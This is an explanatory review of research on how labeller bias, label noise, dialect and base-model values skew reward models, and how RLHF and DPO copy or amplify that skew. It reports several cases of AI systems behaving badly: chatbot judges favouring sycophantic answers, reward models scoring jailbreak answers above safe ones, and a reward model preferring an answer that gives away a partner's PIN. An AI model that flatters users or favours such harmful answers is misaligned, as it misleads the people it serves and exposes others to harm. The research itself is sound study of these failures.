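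The 13-point difference is between the more and less consistent halves of the labellers, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five labellers and took their majority vote. Compared with drawing from all labellers, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdicts on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine both counts. Filtering out the inconsistent labellers alone flipped about 11%.

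The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A careful labeller who rates a question about avoiding self-harm low and a request for methods high may look inconsistent. That labeller would also look more permissive than someone who rates everything on the theme as harmful. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it in advance, though they could repeat some items to detect it. Whether filtering improves a reward model remains untested.

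### Strain and the labeller's state

People may also judge differently when they are upset or exhausted. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that labellers under sustained strain prefer answers that comfort and validate the user immediately and leave practical advice for later. If a share f of the labels comes from strained labellers, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, that answer's overall share rises by f × δ. In the paper's largest illustration, 20% of labels come from strained labellers and strain raises that chance by 15 percentage points, so the overall share rises by 3 points, a fifth of the gap in the rent-or-buy example.

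Because this shift is systematic, it would not average out across labellers. Shared conditions would also make labellers' errors similar, so a large workforce would provide less information than the same number of independent labellers. If labellers worked in teams of 200 and their errors had a correlation of 0.1 within each team, 1,000 of them would provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers.

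Nobody has tested the central claim that labellers' strain shapes a model's emotional style. The numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. There is very little public evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that labellers prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows, but testing it would require company records of individual labellers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot on three versions of Tülu 3, but it would only check whether their measures of emotional style work, not whether labellers' strain caused a model's style.

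### Time, answer order and AI assistance

People may also take shortcuts to get through the work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which respondents did this, some by giving incorrect answers to make a questionnaire less of a burden. In comparisons, shortcuts may favour answers that look thorough, since length and layout are easier to see than mistakes. The guidelines for comparing research reports suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and pairs that took under three minutes were flagged and resampled. This rule may catch careless work, but it can't show how much time pressure changes labels.

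Answer order seems to have a small effect on human labellers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labellers chose the second answer slightly more often, by 5.1%. People may remember the later answer better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. For *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and people were over 90% consistent on average. Developers can randomise the order so that any preference for one position adds noise to the labels rather than a consistent bias. Question order may matter more. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites an experiment in which switching the order of questions about hate speech and offensive language changed how often people applied each label.

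AI suggestions can also change the labels people choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on subjective labelling tasks, people who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but did not work faster. In a much smaller study, *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine participants found that AI labels with explanations at least halved the time they needed, which would probably appeal to a tired worker. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), labellers' attitudes to AI affected how they treated its suggestions even on an objective task, although over half of the participants had not answered the survey about attitudes.

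In these experiments, the researchers supplied the AI suggestions openly. A contractor who secretly pastes both answers into a chatbot may not read them at all, and the chatbot may pick a winner where a person would decline to. When both answers in a PARIKSHA comparison contained made-up facts, people picked a winner 53% of the time and the AI judge did so 87% of the time. In the rent-or-buy example, if a chatbot that always chose X supplied only about 27% of the labels, and the other labellers matched the population, the share for X would rise from 45% to 60%.

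## How does a skew in the labels become a skew in the reward?

The reward model receives the same labels and learns the same scores whether an unbalanced pool of labelers, vague instructions or copied chatbot verdicts raised the share for answer X from 45% to 60%. Suppose the population splits evenly into two groups. People in group A prefer X, the case for buying, in 70% of comparisons, and people in group B prefer it in 20%, so the population prefers X 45% of the time. If recruitment yields a pool that is 80% group A and 20% group B, the pool prefers X 60% of the time.

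The Bradley–Terry loss turns this share into a difference between two scores. Write g for the score of X minus the score of Y. When 60% of the labels favour X, the average loss is

loss = −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

This loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.6, which gives g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = +0.41. Labels from the whole population would have given g = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. The reward gap therefore has the wrong sign, and any training on this reward will favour the answer the population likes less. DPO puts its implied scores into the same loss, so minimising it gives the same gap.

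Not every imbalance reverses the order. In this example, X's share reaches 50% when group A makes up 60% of the pool. If group A made up 55%, Y would still rank first, but its lead would be too small.

None of these labellers made a mistake, so a check for careless work would find nothing. Collecting more labels from the same pool would only bring the fitted gap closer to +0.41.

Since most pairs of answers in real datasets get a single label, the reward model has to infer a general tendency from many similar prompts. If labellers tend to prefer answers that favour buying a home when the questions are about mortgages and house prices, the reward model may learn to give a higher score to any answer that favours owning property, including answers to questions that no labeller saw.

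### Random errors and one-sided errors

Now suppose the pool matches the population but some of the labels are wrong. If 20% of all labels flip at random, X keeps 80% of its 45% and gains 20% of Y's 55%, for a total of 47%. Y still has the higher score, but its lead is smaller. If instead 20% of the labels for Y flip and the labels for X are all correct, X keeps its 45% and gains 11 points, for a total of 56%, which puts it ahead of Y. The one-sided errors reversed the order even though they changed only 11% of all labels, compared with 20% for the random errors.

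| Labels | Share for X | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, no errors | 45% | −0.20 |
| Whole population, 20% of all labels flipped at random | 47% | −0.12 |
| Whole population, 20% of the labels for Y flipped to X | 56% | +0.24 |
| Skewed pool, no errors | 60% | +0.41 |

If a share e of labels flips at random, the distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the response with more labels stays ahead as long as e is below one half. If errors only change labels for Y into labels for X, and Y starts with 55% of the labels, the two are tied once one in eleven of Y's labels has flipped, which is 5% of all labels.

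When labels flip at random, more data can restore the right order but not the full gap. If 20% of labels flip, Y's lead over an even split falls from 5 points to 3, and a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence as with no flips. The estimated gap then settles at −0.12. If 40% flip, the developer needs 25 times as many comparisons. With the one-sided errors, more data only brings the estimate closer to +0.24, which has the wrong sign.

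### How much does noise cost in practice?

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how noisy preferences affect DPO. They had T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, write pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers. A larger reward model supplied the "correct" preferences, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of them before training.

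Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the arithmetic above, since each increase in the flip rate removes a larger share of the remaining useful signal as the rate nears one half. Even at 45% noise, DPO produced answers that beat the SFT model's more than half the time. With completely random labels, it made the model worse.

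Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: random flips, flips concentrated on pairs of similar quality, and random errors in the scores behind the choices. At the same rate, all three did about the same harm, so they concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type does not. None of the three favoured a particular trait, such as length or a preference for buying, so the conclusion doesn't cover systematic bias.

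Noise rates in real data appear to fall in the range where damage is moderate. Gao and colleagues cite research that classed 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark as noisy. They count a label as noisy if it differs from a reference judgement, such as an expert's, so some of those labels may reflect honest disagreement.

A newer experiment gives similar results for a more recent model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 19,852 comparisons, with some of the labels flipped at random. They used another reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. An equally good model would win 50% of the time. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, so the last increase lowered it more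 than either of the first two.

Luo and colleagues took this test from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which attributes unreliable labels to disagreement between labellers, the biases of AI judges, and superficial cues such as length or confident wording. A labeller who is swayed by confident wording will tend to err repeatedly in the same direction. A benchmark that flips labels at random therefore leaves out the errors caused by superficial cues, which are probably more damaging than random ones.

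Luo and colleagues compared the two situations in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. Each answer was a list of numerical features, and the true preference was a direction in the space of those features. They measured the angle between that direction and the one that DPO's loss recovered, averaging over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The angle was about 22 degrees when flips were random and about 34 degrees when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in both set-ups, so the difference between the set-ups comes from the flips. Adjusting the loss for a known flip rate brought the strength of the recovered preferences closer to the truth but hardly changed the angle in either case.

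In SFT, a wrong label is a wrong example answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three models on three tasks: deciding whether a review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers reversed the verdict on the review, or swapped in an answer or translation from another example. The table gives the scores of two of the models, and each task uses a different scale.

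| Task | Model | Correct answers only | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews (accuracy) | Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1) | Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions (F1) | Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
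| Translation (BLEU) | Llama 2 7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Llama 2's question-answering score falls to 52 and then rises to 74 as the noise increases, so no single score is very reliable. The difference between tasks is clearer. Wrong translations did little harm, perhaps because they were spread over thousands of unrelated sentences, so no particular wrong translation became likely. A review has only one possible wrong verdict, so every error makes that verdict more likely. By this reasoning, random wrong answers should do less damage in open-ended SFT than a smaller number of wrong answers that all make the same claim.

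Typing and grammar errors in the input did little harm. Qwen2 still scored 94.2 on reviews when 40% of its examples had typos. *RobustFT* (2024), whose tests include Llama 3.1 8B and noise rates from 30% to 70%, also reports that SFT on noisy answers substantially lowers performance. These figures can't be used to compare how well SFT and DPO tolerate noise, because the tasks, models and measures all differ.

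*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

### Why do lists and jargon earn reward?

A preference label records which answer won but not why. Suppose that labellers pick the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time and ignore layout. Suppose also that when only one answer uses a list, that answer is the more accurate one 70% of the time. The answer with the list then wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of these comparisons. A reward model that can't detect accuracy will fit the labels best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. If it could detect accuracy, the same labels would lead it to reward accuracy alone.

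Any trait that merely accompanies good answers can earn reward in this way, even if the labellers have no bias. The risk is greatest when they judge by something that is hard to detect from the text. Labellers may also like lists for their own sake, and the labels look the same in both cases.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models for five such traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's view even when it is wrong). Two of the models were built on Google's Gemma and two on Meta's Llama, and all four were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

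The researchers first took 2,500 comparisons from that collection. When only one of the two answers used a list, labellers chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper describes these as human choices, although Skywork combines several datasets.

They then built new pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. For each trait, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite that version to remove it. Comparing two rewrites avoids confusing the effect of the trait with side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The reward models gave the higher score to the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and to the longer version in 60.1%.

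The 65.5% and 89.5% figures come from different pairs, so the rise between them does not by itself show amplification. In ordinary data, a list may be less accurate or less relevant than the other answer, and labellers sometimes reject it for that reason. The edited pairs remove most of these differences. People also tended to choose the lists in the edited pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five traits.

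The correlations are stronger evidence because they compare people and reward models on the same edited pairs. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and winning was −0.12 for people, a mild dislike, and +0.36 for reward models, which favoured the traits. The difference was largest for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' choice differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. Reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

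These results rest on only 100 human verdicts per trait, each from three people, and the average over five traits hides people's liking for lists. The link from labels to reward is also clearer for some traits than for others. Labellers' choices in the training data leaned towards lists and jargon. For vagueness, though, the correlation with labellers' choices was about the same in the training data as in the edited pairs, where people and reward models differed sharply, so a simple lean in the labels does not explain why the reward models favoured vague answers. Different labels can still weaken the effect. After Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs that marked the answer with the exaggerated trait as the loser, the models favoured jargon and vagueness much less often.

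### What happens when different groups share one reward model?

In the running example, the reward model's input does not include which group a label came from. If it did, the model could fit a gap of +0.85 for group A and −1.39 for group B. Instead, it fits a pooled gap of +0.41, which matches neither group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, including the labeller's identity or mood and the instructions in force at the time.

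A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is an answer's average probability of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points by their position in each voter's ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

A Borda count can put the majority's favourite second. Suppose a third answer, Z, also argues for renting, but badly. In a new set of labellers, 60% favour buying and prefer a good case for renting to a bad one, so they rank the answers X, Y, Z. The other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Everyone answers consistently and without error.

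| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (buy) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y (rent, good case) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z (rent, poor case) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X beats each of the other answers by a majority, yet Y has the highest average because it beats Z every time. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these numbers puts Y about 0.31 above X. The reward model would then predict that Y beats X in 58% of comparisons, although labellers chose X in 60%. Without Z in the data, X would come first. The reward for an answer therefore depends partly on which other answers the language model happened to write.

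Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% gain 10 points when it mentions the grant. Mentioning it is worth an average of 2 points per user, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

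The same paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because different strengths of preference can produce identical choices. When hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the average benefit. The two can differ when one group cares strongly about a particular kind of answer. Average benefit is not always the better target, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under a Borda count, labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival last.

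Researchers tested the effect of pooling labels made under different instructions. They used Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and a third on both sets, with nothing to show which instruction each label followed. Then they used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

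| Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model fell between the other two on both measures. Each set of labellers had followed its own instructions, but a single score could not represent both sets of choices. Jailbreak answers are often helpful in the narrow sense that they do what the user asked, so the helpfulness labels raised their scores. The result shows that mixed instructions can affect a reward model in practice, but not that the scores followed the Borda count exactly.

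### Dialect and survey opinions

Labels can also skew the reward by leaving out some kinds of text. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines how 17 reward models score African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers took the prompts and answers that weren't about programming from a standard test of reward models and converted them into African American Language, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They compared the converted versions with the originals, which were mostly in what the paper calls White Mainstream English.

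All 17 reward models picked the correct answer less often in the converted text, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but scored the answer with the PIN higher when the request was converted.

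The reward models also gave the converted answers lower scores, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. They scored answers in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for answering in mainstream English, whatever dialect the user wrote in. Users may not always object to this. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't.

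Results were much less consistent for text that people had written or spoken themselves. The researchers also had the reward models score social media posts and transcribed speech alongside mainstream versions by human translators. Six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream versions, nine favoured the African American Language versions and two showed no significant difference. The low scores for converted text may therefore partly reflect awkward wording that no speaker would use. This second test has its own weakness, because the texts were not answers to prompts and the reward models had to score them without any.

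The researchers used an automatic dialect classifier and found little African American Language in the datasets behind these reward models, which they suggest partly explains the lower accuracy. The labellers may have seen very little of the dialect, without necessarily rejecting it, so the reward models had to extrapolate from mainstream text.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. She gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, scored every option, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. She did the same with questions from PRISM. The overall match with people depended mainly on which reward model was tested. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

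The ranking of the groups was more stable. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67, so a group that matched one model well tended to match the others well too. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and party (0.83) and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

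The make-up of the labelling pools doesn't easily explain that last result. The labellers at OpenAI and Anthropic whose education is known were mostly graduates, and a reward model that copied their opinions should match graduates best. But these seven reward models came from other developers, whose labellers may have been different. The method may also matter, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will produce nearly equal percentages and so match whichever groups are most evenly divided, whatever opinions its labellers held.

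Elle found that reward models were less consistent on stereotypes. On questions where "not enough information" was sometimes the right answer, one reward model never chose it and another nearly always did. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably move its scores towards that group's opinions. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

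### Values that come from the base model

Some of a reward model's skew may predate its training on labels. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, its base model, and inherits much of what that model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this inheritance remains after training on the labels.

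They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary as an answer. Christian and others had earlier found that a reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

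The new study covers ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It uses lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "family"). Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma group included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama group, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained.

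The best evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two models' values was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through and never closed. With a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to close. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones did, and they still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons.

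The two reward models had the same labels and settings, so the labels cannot have caused the difference between them. The labels could still have moved both models in the same direction, and the narrowing gap shows that they had some influence. One-word answers are also unlike most of what labellers compare, so the labels may have had little effect on the scores in this test. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several words produced similar patterns, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to single words.

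A reward model's inherited values make it harder to trace its skew back to its labellers. Two developers could buy the same labels, 60% of them favouring X over Y, and use them to train reward models with different inherited values. Both models would probably score X above Y. But on a question about money and family whose answers no labeller had compared, one might score independence higher and the other closeness to relatives.

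## Does each method copy a skew in its data or amplify it?

In the ideal case, SFT copies the proportions in its data. RLHF can copy, amplify or shrink them, depending on the reference model and the KL coefficient.

Suppose 60% of the example answers to the rent-or-buy question are X and 40% are Y. If the model gives X a probability of p, the average SFT loss is

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

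This loss is lowest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The fitted model therefore writes X in 60% of its answers, the same share as in its data and 15 points above the population's 45%.

That holds only if the model draws its answers at random according to its own probabilities. If a developer has it always give the most likely answer, the user sees X every time. Many systems fall in between. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69% X after rescaling. The same settings apply to models trained with RLHF, so they can add to RLHF's own effect on the skew.

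### The solution of the RLHF objective

Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

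β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. RLHF's optimum is therefore π\*, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

Dividing the probability of X by that of Y removes Z:

π\*(X) / π\*(Y) = [π₀(X) / π₀(Y)] × e^(g/β)

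Here g is the reward gap. If the pool favours X in 60% of comparisons, g is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the last factor equals 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model is evenly split and β = 1, the odds of X after RLHF are 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 60%, matching the split in the labels exactly. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7, which is a probability of 57.7/58.7 = 98.3%.

Suppose the same pool also wrote the SFT examples, so that the reference model already gives X 60% of the time. The pool's preference then counts twice, once through the examples and once through the comparisons, so with β = 1 the odds of X are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.

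| Share of X in the reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 45% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 69% | 77% | 99% |

In the top row, RLHF reduces the skew towards X. Labellers chose X in 60% of comparisons, but its share is only 14% at β = 1 because the reference model rarely recommends buying.

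These values of β are for scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so rescaling the scores changes the strength of the optimisation, and β values from different projects may not be comparable.

An unbiased pool doesn't prevent amplification. With labels from the whole population, the gap is −0.20, and a model optimised from an evenly split reference gives X 45% of the time at β = 1 but only 12% at β = 0.1. A 15-point difference between the two labelling pools thus becomes a difference between 12% and 98%. Strong optimisation exaggerates the majority preference in the pool, and the pool's bias determines which preference that is.

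Developers often want a model to exaggerate the majority view. If 60% of labellers pick the correct answer to an arithmetic question, a model that gives that answer 98% of the time is better than one that copies the labellers' error rate. Exaggeration does harm when people reasonably disagree, or when most labellers are wrong.

DPO has the same optimum because its loss comes from the same formula. If every comparison favours X, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the fitted gap has no limit. The optimum under both methods is then to give X 100% of the time, at any β.

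Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. If the reference model produces X and Y equally often, the best of four answers is X unless all four are Y, so it is X 94% of the time. A pool that favoured X in 51% of comparisons would produce the same 94%.

### Preference collapse and what causes it

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes "preference collapse", in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences, and traces it to the reference model. If the reference model produces X 1% of the time and labellers favour X in 60% of comparisons, the optimal model at β = 1 produces X only 1.5% of the time, so even a majority preference almost disappears. If the reference model gives X no probability at all, no reward can make the trained model produce it.

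In a test of how often reference models are this lopsided, Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B each wrote two answers to every prompt. Each reference model usually gave one of its answers a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

This test probably overstates the problem for opinions. Longer answers are nearly always less likely, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten extra tokens at a probability of 0.5 each make an answer about a thousand times less likely, whatever its content. Xiao and colleagues also suggest length as a possible explanation. The rent-or-buy question depends on the total probability of all the ways to recommend buying, which two individual texts don't measure.

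Other researchers blame different parts of the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which it says gives too much weight to majority opinions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes the model towards less diversity, and that the penalty only counteracts this. Without a penalty, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if labellers preferred it by 51% to 49%.

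These explanations are compatible because, at the optimum, the log-odds of X are the reference model's log-odds plus g/β. When β = 1, g/β matches the labellers' preference, and any distortion comes from the reference model. When β is small, g/β dominates, and the distortion comes mostly from the reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model allows. The 98.3% case also meets this standard because Y keeps 1.7%, but a user who asks the question once will almost certainly not see Y.

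### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the model's answers match the reward model's preferences. They proved that the only kind that works replaces the KL term with −log π(y | x), apart from additions that don't change the optimum. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The average of the second term is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how varied they are. The optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so a reward gap of 0.41 yields 60% X regardless of the reference model. Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance from the reference model does not produce this result.

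In its pure form, the method produced bad text because the entropy term rewards variety of any kind, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from 2,344 equally likely options. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 under standard RLHF.

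The researchers therefore used the entropy term only for answers that the reference model finds reasonably likely and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the distance between each trained model's preferences over pairs of answers and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. This distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and by 29% to 41% across both models. Most of the mismatch remained, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. The work has appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

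*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a more flexible version, Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty is the sum of two parts, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards staying close to the reference model, and this method gives each part its own weight. If the weights are a and b, the optimum is proportional to

π₀(y)^(b/a) · e^(r(y)/a)

Standard RLHF sets both weights, a and b, to β, while preference matching sets a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a reference model that gives X 60% of the time gives it 61% of the time after training, compared with 69% under standard RLHF at β = 1. Models trained with separate weights produced more varied text and represented a wider range of social views.

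Preference matching reproduces the preferences in the reward model, and therefore those of the labelling pool, so it does not correct the pool's 15-point gap from the population. Xiao and colleagues intend it only for questions without a single correct answer, so a developer would also have to decide which questions those are.

### Labellers' taste for familiar text

Labellers can make a model's answers more uniform without favouring either side of a question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They use the log-probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

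r(x, y) = true usefulness + α log π₀(y | x)

where a positive α means that typical answers get extra reward. Putting this into the closed-form solution gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true usefulness / β)

The exponent on π₀ is now greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If several answers are equally useful, the one that was already most common becomes more common relative to the others. Suppose X and Y are equally useful, the reference model produces X 60% of the time and Y 40%, and α/β = 1. The ratio of X to Y rises from 1.5 to 1.5² = 2.25, so X rises to 69% although no labeller preferred its content.

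To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which labellers rated each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5, another pretrained model. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

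This is good evidence that typical answers do better, but quality may explain some of the effect. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clearer writing is probably more predictable too.

The estimate also needs converting before it goes into the formula, because the researchers measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, instead of the 6.7 that the unconverted estimate would give. Typicality bias of the measured size could still considerably narrow the range of short answers, but for long ones the formula predicts a much weaker effect than 0.57 suggests.

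The researchers found a large narrowing when they followed one 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 through its training. They scored how much its answers to the same creative-writing prompt differed from one another, with 0 meaning identical in meaning. The score fell from 22.5 for the pretrained model to 5.3 after DPO. Some of the fall happened during SFT, which uses no comparisons, so labellers' choices between Tülu's answers can't explain all of it. But SFT may have copied a narrow style that the models that generated most of Tülu's examples had acquired from their own preference training.

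The model still retains the rarer answers to some extent. When the researchers asked for five answers with a probability for each, a technique they call verbalized sampling, the model's diversity score after DPO was about 15. In tests on commercial and open models, the technique made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did. The stated probabilities may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 93% coverage, compared with 87% for the same request with probabilities.

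### When does RLHF increase a behaviour?

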